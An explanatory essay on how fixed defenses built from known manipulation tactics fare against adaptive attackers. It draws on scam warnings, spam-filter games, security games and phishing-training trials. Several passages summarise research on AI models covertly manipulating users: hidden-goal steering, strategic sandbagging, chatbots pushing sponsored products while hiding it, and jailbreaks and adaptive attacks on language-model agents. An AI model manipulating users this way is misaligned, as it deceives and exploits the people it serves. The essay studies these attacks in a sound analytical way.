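# Adaptive attackers and defenses built from known manipulation tactics

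## What does it mean to build a defense from known manipulation tactics?

Defenses against manipulation are the advice, training and software that help people resist fraud, covert advertising and other influence that works by deception or by exploiting a weakness. Most are built by collecting and describing the methods that earlier manipulators used, then teaching people or programs to spot them, though manipulators can read the same descriptions. Police forces, banks and consumer agencies build such defenses against scams, and researchers have begun to build them for AI systems that talk with people.

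Avon and Somerset Police, a force in the west of England, tell the public to check messages for five things: a claim of authority, urgency, an appeal to emotion, scarcity, and a link to current events. Suppose that Margaret owes a builder called Dan £2,400 for new gutters, and that she gets this text:

> This is your bank's fraud team. The hackers in this week's news are emptying accounts and yours is next. We have only a few secure accounts left. Transfer £2,400 to the account below within the hour or you will lose it.

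All five signs are there, and if Margaret remembers even one of them she has a reason to stop. Now the same criminal tries again:

> Hi Margaret, it's Dan who did your gutters. We've changed banks, so could you transfer the £2,400 to the account below? Whenever suits you is fine.

The rewritten message claims to come from Dan, who is not an official. It sets no deadline, and nothing in it is frightening, scarce or topical, but it still asks Margaret to transfer £2,400 to a thief's account. The rewrite took the criminal more work, since he had to find out that Margaret owed Dan money. A longer list of tactics would not easily fix the problem, because the real Dan would send the same words if he had changed banks. A rule that flagged those words would produce false alarms, which are honest messages or people that a defense mistakes for manipulative ones. Ringing Dan on the number she already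 has would help Margaret. This is a tactic-independent defense, meaning that it checks the action regardless of what persuaded her to take it.

### Manipulation, persuasion and the attacker who tries again

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, usually without that person's knowledge. Open persuasion offers reasons the other person can weigh. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, following the philosophers Robert Noggle and Daniel Susser. In their account, a persuader argues openly for a position, while a manipulator pursues an objective that the other person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Shen and colleagues look for hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, but do not require all three in every case.

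Other researchers define manipulation almost entirely by its hidden goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective the user cannot see. The two approaches can differ on cases such as a chatbot that earns a commission and gives true, relevant reasons for recommending a product. This is manipulation under the narrower definition because the goal is hidden, but under the broader one it depends on whether silence about the commission amounts to deceit.

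What makes something manipulation is mostly hidden, so anyone who builds a defense from past cases has to work with visible signs that tend to accompany it, such as a deadline, a gift card or a spelling mistake. Neither definition mentions these signs. A one-hour deadline is a good sign of fraud in Margaret's first text, but it is ordinary in a message about a parking meter.

A static defense keeps the same rules while attackers probe it. A printed leaflet is static, and so is a spam filter between updates. An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the defense and the results of earlier attempts, as the criminal did when he dropped the bank and became Dan. A program that rewrites its message after each refusal is also an adaptive attacker.

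### Where the lists come from

The simplest kind of list is a list of red flags, surface signs that people learn to treat as warnings. The US Federal Trade Commission publishes four, which UW–Madison Extension's *Scam Prevention* (2024) turns into four Ps: scammers pretend to be from an organisation you know, mention a problem or a prize, put you under pressure to act at once, and tell you to pay in a specific way. An agency makes such a list by reading complaints, looking for features that many of them share, and keeping those that an ordinary person can check in a few seconds. "Pretend" is a sensible inclusion, since imposture was the most frequent form of fraud in the agency's 2025 figures, with more than a million reports, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

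Many people absorb these warnings. In a survey by AARP, the American organisation for older people, 82% of adults knew that a request to buy gift cards to settle an urgent financial matter is a scam, and 66% knew the same about a request to pay in bitcoin.

A scam script gives more information than a single red flag because it lays out the usual steps in one type of fraud, from first contact to payment. For the FTC's review of text-message scams in 2024, staff hand-sorted a random sample of 1,000 reports in which people had described what happened. Five scripts covered about half of all reported text frauds: the parcel that cannot arrive, the phony job, the fake fraud alert, the unpaid road toll, and the "wrong number" text. Each has its own lure, the story a deceptive message tells to get its reader to act. In the fake fraud alert, a text asks about a large purchase and invites a YES or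 NO. Anyone who answers reaches a false fraud department, which tells them all their money is at risk and then pressures them to move it somewhere "safe". Margaret's first text is a shortened version of this script. Someone who knows a script can anticipate the next step, but these five scripts don't cover the other half of reported text frauds.

The most ambitious lists are tactic taxonomies, in which researchers classify ways to influence people. These taxonomies are used to train people, label data for detection software, or audit AI systems. They also supply material for inoculation, which is training that shows people a weakened form of manipulation and how to refute it before they meet the real thing. Taxonomies come mostly from published studies, so they depend less on complaints than red flags and scripts do, and more on what researchers have thought to study.

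### What never enters the record

Complaint records miss most consumer fraud. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three national surveys and found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of instances. The FTC cites the same paper as finding that only 4.8% complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Raval, in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, compared the number of complaints with the number of victims in four law enforcement cases and found that complaints were lower by "several orders of magnitude".

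Low reporting would not by itself spoil a list. If the victims of every kind of scam complained at the same low rate, a thousand complaints would still show the right mix. The damage comes a step earlier, because people have to notice manipulation before they can report it:

reports = people manipulated × share who notice × share of those who report

Suppose two manipulation tactics each work on 10,000 people, and one in twenty of the victims who notice reports it to an authority. If half the victims of the first tactic notice, there will be 250 reports of it. If one in a hundred victims of the second notices, there will be five. Someone compiling a list of known tactics from reports would put the first near the top and might never see the second, although both worked on the same number of people. A tactic that nobody notices produces no reports, however common it is.

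It is hard to learn from surveys how often people fail to notice fraud. In 2022 AARP resurveyed 890 people who had earlier described spending money in situations that were fraudulent, though the earlier survey had not called them that. When asked directly, 81% said that they had not lost money to a scam. The researchers suggested that these people were unaware of the fraud, had forgotten it, or were too embarrassed to admit it. Only the first explanation is a failure to notice. Embarrassment does play a part. *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (Senior Housing News, 2011) describes a survey that included 723 people whom law enforcement agencies had on file as victims. Of those over 55, 37% acknowledged being victims, compared with 56% of the younger ones.

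Manipulation is easier to identify in an experiment, because the experimenters know whom they tried to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants picked one. With a chatbot instructed to push those titles, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% said afterwards that they had perceived any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7% picked a sponsored book and 14.6% perceived bias. Concealment therefore reduced the chatbot's success by about a third, but the rate was still nearly double that of the search page. The researchers asked participants directly about bias, and a shopper whom nobody asks would presumably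 notice less.

People who are wary of a source can still fail to notice its influence. In the experiment behind *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted AI-written summaries less than reviews by other users. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

Only 11% of the text-scam reports that the FTC received in 2024 mentioned lost money. Much of the material for lists of text scams therefore comes from people on whom the scam apparently did not work.

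For fraud that ends in missing money, the record is probably a good deal better than the arithmetic above suggests. Victims tend to discover the theft eventually, when their savings are gone or the investment site stops paying out, and then trace it back to the first message. Investigators also find victims who never complained. But a shopper or voter steered by a biased assistant has no missing money to discover, so lists drawn from reported cases are likely to be weakest for this kind of manipulation.

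### Three taxonomies

The best-known taxonomy, and the shortest, comes from the social psychologist Robert Cialdini. His book *Influence* (1984) sets out six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), commitment and consistency, social proof (people do what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. He later added unity, the pull of a shared identity. Cialdini drew on laboratory experiments and on time he spent undercover in training programmes for salespeople and fundraisers. The undercover work partly avoids the selection problem, because he learned from people who exert influence and did not have to wait for their targets to complain. But trainers teach what they believe works, and they may be wrong.

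*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques under 15 strategies, drawn from research in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language technology. Each entry has a name, a definition and a worked example, such as using the technique to persuade someone to quit smoking. The techniques include "logical appeal", "foot-in-the-door", "storytelling", "anchoring" and "false promises". The taxonomy also classes strategies as ethical or unethical according to whether they leave the recipient worse off. Threats, deception and social sabotage, which cover nine techniques, are classed as unethical. Time pressure is classed as ethical, although it often appears on lists of red flags. That is defensible, because some deadlines are real, but a program that correctly recognises time pressure still hasn't determined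 whether anyone is being manipulative.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a taxonomy for auditing AI systems. It sorts 15 manipulation strategies, mostly taken from earlier studies of AI behaviour, into three groups. Six strategies distort information. They include fabrication, fake authority and "obfuscation", which means shifting definitions so that a risk sounds smaller. Another five, such as false urgency, flattery and emotional blackmail, target emotions. The other four are strategic, such as "strategic sandbagging", in which an AI that already favours one conclusion presents itself as neutral so that the user is less wary.

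To measure these strategies, Yue and colleagues had an AI model generate scenarios from a few handmade examples, then screened the scenarios by hand and kept 1,000. They gave each of 13 AI models a hidden goal and a description of the user's weak points, and let it talk for four turns with another model that played the user. A separate AI judge scored each of the 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on every strategy. No human users took part, so the results show what models attempt but are little evidence of what works on people.

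Two of the 15 strategies never appeared: clinging to a claim after the user has refuted it, and flatly denying the user's own experience. Yue and colleagues think that ordinary safety training already penalises such crude behaviour, so models turn to subtler kinds. That is plausible, but four turns with a simulated user may also have offered few occasions for either strategy. Because the scoring covered only these 15 strategies, any other would have been recorded as the nearest match or missed entirely. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that automated scoring might not capture novel tactics well.

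### Three kinds of novelty

A tactic is novel relative to a defense if it is not on the list of tactics that the defense's makers built it from. Dan's text matches none of the police force's five signs, but any bank investigator would recognize it as the changed-bank-details trick. It also matters whether a tactic is new in its wording, in its amount or combination, or in the weakness it exploits.

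Attackers can change the wording of a manipulation tactic without changing the tactic itself. For years, people were advised to look for bad grammar in phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that try to get passwords, money or personal information from their readers. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now writes in *Recognize and Report Phishing* that bad grammar "used to be" a common sign, and that AI has given some of these emails perfect grammar and spelling. The emails still invent payment problems and link to copied websites, and the other warning signs on the agency's list still apply.

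Manipulation can be new only in how it combines familiar tactics or how much it uses them. The "wrong number" scam starts with a stray text, perhaps an invitation to coffee. The scammer befriends anyone who replies, often with a hint of romance, and later claims to be a successful investor and offers to share some tricks. People report losing tens of thousands of dollars on the fake investment platforms involved. Romance fraud and investment fraud are both old, but a standard warning about romance fraud is to beware of a new friend who asks for money, and this friend seems to be offering help. The amount of a tactic can also matter. A salesman can flatter a customer for an afternoon, while a chatbot could do it every day for a year without any single compliment seeming excessive.

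The hardest weakness to identify is one that no list names. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a possible example. People wrote with an AI assistant that kept suggesting opinionated text. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered, and its framing ended up in their own sentences and tone. The paper suggests that this can shape what writers believe, though it describes the work as "not strictly causal". If so, a list of red flags would help little, because it is meant for inspecting messages from somebody else, and here the message is the writer's own draft.

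Search results are an older candidate. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites research from 2015 which found that biased search rankings could shift voting preferences without people's knowledge, by up to 80% in some demographic groups. By then, people had been searching the web for about twenty years. Arguably, neither weakness is really new. The 2015 researchers suspected that the effect came from trust in whatever an algorithm produces, which resembles Cialdini's principle of authority, and newspaper editors have always presented material selectively. But stretching the old entries to include these cases makes them so broad that they cover nearly everything, and a warning to be careful with anything one trusts would offer little defense.

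Changes in wording are easy to test, since an experimenter can send out an old message and a reworded one and count the clicks. Testing changes in how much a tactic is used, or how tactics are combined, takes longer studies that use real conversations and measure whether people changed their minds. The evidence about weaknesses that aren't on any list is mostly indirect, because a researcher who can design a test for one has already partly identified it. People who cope well with reworded emails may still be defenseless against changes in amount or combination, or against attacks on an unlisted weakness.

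## Why does a fixed defense lose to an attacker who can try again?

Security engineers had a standard argument about this problem long before anyone worried about persuasive chatbots. An attacker can study a defense that stays the same. If each attempt takes little effort and he can see which ones fail, he will sooner or later find a message that gets past the defense, and he can then use it on everyone who relies on that defense. The argument is good, but its conditions hold better for some manipulators than for others.

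### Assume that the attacker has read the leaflet

The oldest part of the argument is a rule for military codes that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. As Petitcolas (2023) gives it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher system must not require secrecy, and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Security should depend only on the key, a secret that the users can easily change. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws the wider lesson that any secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

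A list of red flags fails this test badly. Avon and Somerset Police have to publish their five signs because people can't look for signs they haven't heard of, but a criminal can read the same page and learn what to leave out. The list has no key that the police could change afterwards. By contrast, knowing that Margaret rings Dan to check new bank details doesn't help the criminal unless he can also answer Dan's phone.

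In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who had designed firewalls, objected to "enumerating badness", which means listing every known threat, blocking those and letting everything else through. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and the list could never be finished because, by the industry estimates he cited, between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He thought it would be far easier to list those and refuse to run anything else, which would also stop viruses that nobody had identified yet.

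Ranum had tried both approaches himself in 1994, when he wrote software to search a firewall's records for signs of trouble. His first version looked for known problems. The second discarded entries he knew to be harmless and showed him the rest, which included problems he would never have thought to look for. He extended his complaint to training people. He thought teaching users to recognise bad emails was like endlessly repairing faulty software, and that anyone who relied on it should expect to "patch" their users every week.

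Ranum's objection applies to lists of manipulation tactics better than his remedy does. He could list his 30 programs because he had installed them. Margaret could probably list the accounts she pays and be suspicious of any new one, but she couldn't list all the honest things people might say to her next year. A list of approved arguments would be useless, since a liar can use any of them. Listing what is good works for payments and other actions where there are few good cases, but it helps little in deciding what to believe.

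### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

Ranum argued from experience. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) quantified the contest by modeling it as a game between two players. The Classifier runs a filter that sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail. The Adversary is a spammer who can alter his own emails but nobody else's.

Both players have costs. The Classifier loses a little when spam gets in and much more when the filter blocks an honest email. In some settings he also pays to collect information, as counter-terrorism officers do when they put people under surveillance. The spammer gains when an email arrives, but pays for every change he makes to it, because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. He therefore rewrites an email only when

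cost of the cheapest version that passes < gain from getting it through

The filter in the study was a common type called naive Bayes. It gives each word a score:

score of a word = log (how often it appears in spam ÷ how often it appears in honest mail)

The filter adds up the word scores and blocks any email whose total is above a threshold. Suppose an email scores 7 and the threshold is 4, so the spammer has to lower the score by 3. If "syntax" and "grammar" score −1.5 each, because they are common in honest mail and rare in spam, he can add both and get through. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer gains 20 for a delivered email and loses 1 for each added word, so he comes out 18 ahead without removing any of his sales pitch.

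The players move in turn. First the Classifier builds a filter from old emails, as though nobody would react to it. The spammer, who knows exactly how the filter works, then makes the easiest changes that get his emails through. Finally the Classifier rebuilds the filter, knowing how the spammer chooses his changes.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this with 2,412 honest emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They counted blocking an honest email as ten times as bad as missing a spam email. Before the spammer reacted, the filter missed 94 spam emails. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, and 408 when he could only swap words for synonyms. With added words, the rebuilt filter missed 93 spam emails and blocked no honest email. With synonyms, it missed 164.

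The filter failed completely when the spammer moved last and recovered when the Classifier did, so the result doesn't prove that attackers win. When the researchers let the game run for many more rounds, it never settled. Words that the spammer used as padding began to look like signs of spam, so he dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

The game favors the spammer by giving him perfect knowledge of the filter, which real spammers lack. But it also favors the Classifier by giving it a complete list of the kinds of changes the spammer can make and the penalty for each. This excludes spammers who invent a trick that isn't on the list, though they most resemble a manipulator with a novel tactic.

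### The advantage of moving second

A smaller game shows how much the order of moves matters. Suppose a bank has the staff to screen for only one of three tactics: the fake fraud team, the fake builder or the fake investment adviser. If a criminal can see which one the bank has chosen, he uses another and always succeeds. If the bank picks one at random each morning and keeps the choice secret, he succeeds two times in three, whichever tactic he uses. If the bank can screen for k tactics out of n, choosing them at random and in secret lowers his chance of success from 1 to 1 − k/n.

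The bank can even announce that it chooses at random. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes games of this type, in which the attacker may know the probabilities but not which option the defender will play. Like Kerckhoffs's key, the morning's draw is a small secret, and the bank replaces it every day. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program based on this idea to help decide where to set up road checkpoints and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014).

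The bank can screen for some tactics more often than others. Suppose the criminal makes £6,000 per victim by posing as the fraud team and £3,000 with either of the other two tactics. If the bank screens for each tactic a third of the time, he will pose as the fraud team and make £4,000 per attempt on average. If it screens for the fake fraud team 60% of the time and for the others 20% each, he averages £2,400 whichever he chooses, so knowing the odds doesn't help him.

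A defender often can't tell whether an attacker has studied the defense. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a broad class of games between a defender and an attacker, the defender doesn't need to know, because the best strategy against an attacker who has studied the defense is also a best reply to one who hasn't. This often stops being true when the attacker can strike several targets at once, as someone sending texts in bulk can.

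Randomness is a much weaker defense when failure costs the attacker almost nothing, which is another way scams differ from airport security. A bomber caught at a checkpoint will not be back the next day with a better plan, but a scammer whose text the bank blocks has lost only the price of a text and can try again. In the game with three tactics, he fails one time in three, but he fails twice in a row only one time in nine, and five times in a row only one time in 243.

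### What repetition and feedback add

If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a defense stops 98% of attempts, so p is 0.02. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. His chance is already better than even after 35 attempts. If the defense let through only 1% of attempts, he would still have a 63% chance over 100 attempts. To keep that chance down to 5%, the defense would have to let through only about one attempt in 2,000.

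The word "independent" matters because a hundred copies of one text sent to one unchanging filter amount to a single attempt. The filter will treat them all alike. If a scammer instead tries 100 different people, there is an 87% chance that at least one falls for it, but Margaret's own risk is still 2%. A police force has reason to worry about the larger figure, but Margaret faces it only if the same criminal keeps coming back to her with something different.

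So far the attacker has learned nothing from his failures. Suppose a defense checks 20 yes/no cues, such as whether the message names a deadline or comes from a known sender, and only one combination passes. An attacker who blindly tries the 2²⁰ combinations (a little over a million), without repeating any, will need about 524,000 tries on average, which takes about six days at one try per second. If he gets feedback on each cue separately, he can test them one at a time and will know the combination after at most 20 tries, or 20 seconds.

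Real defenses tend to fall between these extremes, since a filter usually reveals only whether the whole message passed. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how much an attacker can learn from such pass-or-fail answers. They considered Dalvi and colleagues' spammer unrealistic because he starts out knowing everything, and asked what he could discover by experiment, which depends on the filter's rule. If a filter blocks only messages that have every feature on some list, an attacker can work out the list in n tests, where n is the number of features he has to consider. But if almost every combination fails and the few that pass are unrelated, he learns little from each answer and has to rely on luck or blind search.

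An attacker can fairly easily beat a filter that adds up scores for words, without learning how it works. Lowd and Meek showed that finding out whether a particular word matters at all can be computationally intractable. Yet when all changes count equally, he needs only a manageable number of tests to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

People probably reveal more to an attacker than filters do. Someone who tells a caller "my bank would never ring me about this" shows him which part of his story failed. A caller who hears enough such explanations can build a better story for the next person.

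### What happened when researchers attacked after the defense was finished

Machine learning researchers saw this in practice when their own defenses failed. In the 2010s, they found that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Other researchers proposed defenses, tested them on existing attacks, and reported good results.

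Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied how nine defenses from a single conference worked and designed new attacks against them. Seven of the defenses relied on disrupting the signal that existing attacks followed when searching for a harmful change, but the harmful changes were still there to find. The new attacks beat six of the seven completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there isn't any. The same asymmetry applies to manipulation.

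One defense performed as its makers had claimed. They had trained the program on altered pictures that they kept generating against the program itself, so it had in effect faced an adaptive attacker throughout training. It still labelled 47% of altered pictures correctly, which is far from safe, but several other defenses scored at or near zero. Athalye and colleagues noted that this training gave only limited protection against other types of alteration.

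By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen of these defenses and got past every one, though they didn't try to reduce each program's accuracy to zero. A common fault in the original tests was reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defense, which made it a fixed test of the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and concluded that people had to tune each attack by hand.

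The pattern returned with language models, the programs behind chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces a 2026 benchmark that compares first attempts with later ones. In its 21 scenarios, one language model tries to manipulate another that is working as an agent. The attacking model received the target's earlier replies and could change its approach without a person tuning it. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds, depending on the models.

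Repetition alone may explain some of that rise. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so we can't tell from the rise alone how much adapting helped the attackers. Other results in the paper suggest that they did explore different kinds of attack. Their attacks had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a defense built from the older collections would have had few similar examples to draw on. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

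Jain and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since replaced by newer versions, had similar overall failure rates of 8.3% and 11.1%. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The 60% is a rough estimate from a small number of trials, but the gap is large. An attacker who finds such a scenario can keep using it, and the low overall rate is then a poor guide to the risk.

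All these experiments were attacks on software. The researchers who attacked the image programs had full access to their targets and could test changes on them as often as they liked. Nobody has a copy of Margaret to practise on, so the success rates can't be applied to people. But tests of people can have the same weakness as tests of software. If people who took a course on scams do well on a quiz made of last year's scam emails, the result shows only that they can spot known tactics, just as the nine defenses Athalye and colleagues examined had been shown to work only against attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

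### Which manipulators fit the argument?

The argument rests on four assumptions. Each attempt must take few resources, because repetition doesn't help an attacker who can make only one. The attacker must be able to see what worked. The defense must stay the same while the attacker searches. In experiments with image classifiers, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers who adjust as they go get past fixed countermeasures, and that the countermeasures then have to adjust too. Finally, there must be some approach that gets past the defense and still does what the attacker wants.

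A defense that attackers can evade may still be worth having if evading it forces them to use weaker methods. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer gives up if disguising an email costs more than the email would earn him. Disguise can also make an attack less effective. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop chatbot was about a third less successful when it had to hide what it was doing.

The assumption that each attempt takes little effort fits a scammer who sends texts in bulk very well. It fits the criminal who posed as Dan less well, because he had to find out about Margaret's gutters. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose effort hardly depends on the number of targets from attacks that take effort for each person. Someone making the second kind reaches far fewer people, so he needs victims who are worth more than average and a way to identify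 them. Many people may be safe from the fake Dan simply because they aren't worth the research. If AI makes that research easy, they lose this protection even if they behave exactly as before.

A scammer knows when somebody pays, but silence could mean that a filter stopped the text, that the recipient saw through it, or that she was on holiday. Defenses change at different speeds, since email companies keep retraining their filters while a leaflet may sit in a library for years. The scammer has many ways to change the start of a scam, where a false message can be word for word the same as an honest one. He has fewer options at the end, because he has to collect the money somehow and few honest businesses ask for gift cards.

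**A propagandist**, someone who tries to shift the opinions of a whole population, can also make many attempts at little expense. He can count likes and shares within minutes, but these measure attention and may mislead him, since a post that millions of people share in disgust may have persuaded nobody. The result he cares about might be the outcome of an election that happens once every four years and has many other causes. He can therefore quickly learn to get past a platform's rules and attract an audience without learning whether he is changing minds. He has more options than the scammer, since he never needs a payment and can mislead people with a careful selection of true facts. Lessons in spotting propaganda change slowly, so they are close to a fixed defense, whereas platforms can change their rules at any time.

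**An AI in a long conversation** has the best feedback of the three. Each message takes it almost no effort, and the user replies within seconds, often giving reasons. If one argument for a product fails because the user is worried about the price, the next can address the price. Nobody will update a leaflet during the conversation. Ordinary helpful conversation also includes praise, advice and selective emphasis, and a system could steer the user a good deal with those alone.

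Jain and colleagues' targets met every round as a fresh interaction, but a user remembers earlier attempts. A person who has caught a chatbot in one clumsy lie will read its next messages more suspiciously or leave the conversation. Attempts within one conversation are therefore not independent, and an early failure can make later attempts less likely to succeed. This protects people only from attempts they notice, and it protects them less if the attacker adapted before the conversation began. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot on millions of past conversations and rewards whatever ended in a purchase. Other customers saw the failed attempts, and a new user sees only the approach that remained after training.

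## How much do red flags and anti-phishing training protect when the message changes?

Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. In a practice called embedded training, anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick and points out the red flags. Employers vary the emails, and a few have left some staff untrained for comparison, so their records show how trained staff cope when the next message looks different.

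### Ten emails to 19,500 hospital employees

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The centre sent more than 19,500 employees a fake phishing email each month, drawn from a set of ten with different lures. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Those in the control group saw only an error page after clicking. Two groups got general advice, one as a page to read and the other as an exercise with questions. The last two got training in the same formats, but based on the email they had just clicked. The order of the emails varied between employees so that a month with an easy-to-spot email wouldn't look like progress.

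On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of lure made far more difference. Only 1.8% of all recipients clicked the link in an email about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked one about the vacation policy. These are the shares who clicked on seven of the ten emails:

| Lure | Untrained group | Trained groups, lowest to highest |
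|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds but made almost no difference to the vacation email. It also lowered the click rate on the dress code email by about three percentage points, so it didn't work only against weak lures. Four times as many people clicked on the vacation policy email as on the benefits enrolment email, although both were about staff benefits, so the general topic didn't determine how many people clicked.

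All employees also had to take a yearly security course, with videos and quizzes that covered phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in clicking between people who had finished it in the past month and people who hadn't taken it for over a year.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing email, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The second figure is a running total, which can only rise, though UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes the increase as more people falling for the emails as time went on. Repeated attempts would produce most of this increase anyway. On average, about 13% of recipients clicked on each email, and at that rate eight independent attempts would lead about two-thirds of employees to click at least once. The actual total was lower because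 some people clicked several times.

### Most people barely saw the training

Employees saw the training only if they clicked. They completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering employees a training page, and is weaker evidence about people who have thoroughly learned the warning signs.

Employees who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than people in the same groups who hadn't. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that employees who finished the read-only page showed no such improvement, although they too had chosen to finish. This is some evidence that the exercise taught people something, but it took more commitment to finish, because employees had to answer every question, whereas they could scroll to the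 end of the page. Only 15.6% of sessions with the general exercise were completed, compared with 32.6% for the general page, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more diligent than those who finished the page.

Even if the whole 19% came from learning, and every employee could learn as much, a lure that 30% of people would click without training would still get clicks from about 26%, because the 19% is a reduction in the odds of clicking.

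### Can a new lure outweigh the training?

The strongest lure, an email about vacation, had a click rate 29 percentage points higher than the weakest, an Outlook email. That gap was about 17 times the average benefit of training. Trained employees clicked on the vacation email far more often than untrained employees clicked on the Outlook one. A criminal who had been sending the Outlook email could gain far more clicks by switching to the vacation email than he had lost to training. He could find the stronger email by sending a few hundred of each and counting the clicks.

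But nobody in the trial was adapting to the training. The emails were stock templates from Proofpoint, whose training material the hospital also used. The results show how much lures differ in strength, but not how much an attacker could gain by studying the training and leaving out whatever it warns about. Such an attacker might do better than the templates, or might find that an email with no warning signs also gives people less reason to click. The 29-point gap also includes some very weak lures, which a competent criminal would soon drop even if the staff were untrained.

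The trial suggests that training of this kind leaves so many people vulnerable to a good lure that attackers hardly need to study the training. It provides less evidence about what would happen if training were good enough to force attackers to adapt.

### What other trials found about training and reminders

In an earlier trial, training appeared to do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half were to be shown an optional training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. About 73% of all clicks led to a more dangerous action, such as typing a password into the fake site or running code in an attachment. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks, so their figures probably overstate how many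 people would have given anything away.

The harm may have occurred because the training page made people feel protected. In interviews for a later study by some of the same researchers, some employees said they had thought the page meant the IT department had stopped a real attack.

The 2021 trial also tested warning banners. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group whose fake emails carried a short notice saying they looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times. That is a far bigger improvement than any training page has produced in these trials. A longer notice that listed the reasons was not significantly better. However, the company put the banners on emails it knew were fake. In ordinary use, software can only add a banner to an email it detects as suspicious, so the emails it misses will arrive without one.

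The later study was an attempt to find out which part of embedded training works. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. They then looked at people who had fallen for at least one:

- Of those who got no feedback, 7.9% submitted login details on all three fake sites.
- Of those who got the training page, 0.7% did.
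- Of those who got only an email the next morning telling them they had failed, 1.5% did.

These percentages represent about ten people, one person and two people, so the difference between the last two is not meaningful. The click figures are more reliable. Employees who got only the email clicked on fewer later phishing emails than those who got the training page. Lain and colleagues concluded that training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, and that its content adds little. But the email also threatened compulsory training after a second failure and went to the employee's manager, so some people may have become careful because they were worried about their manager.

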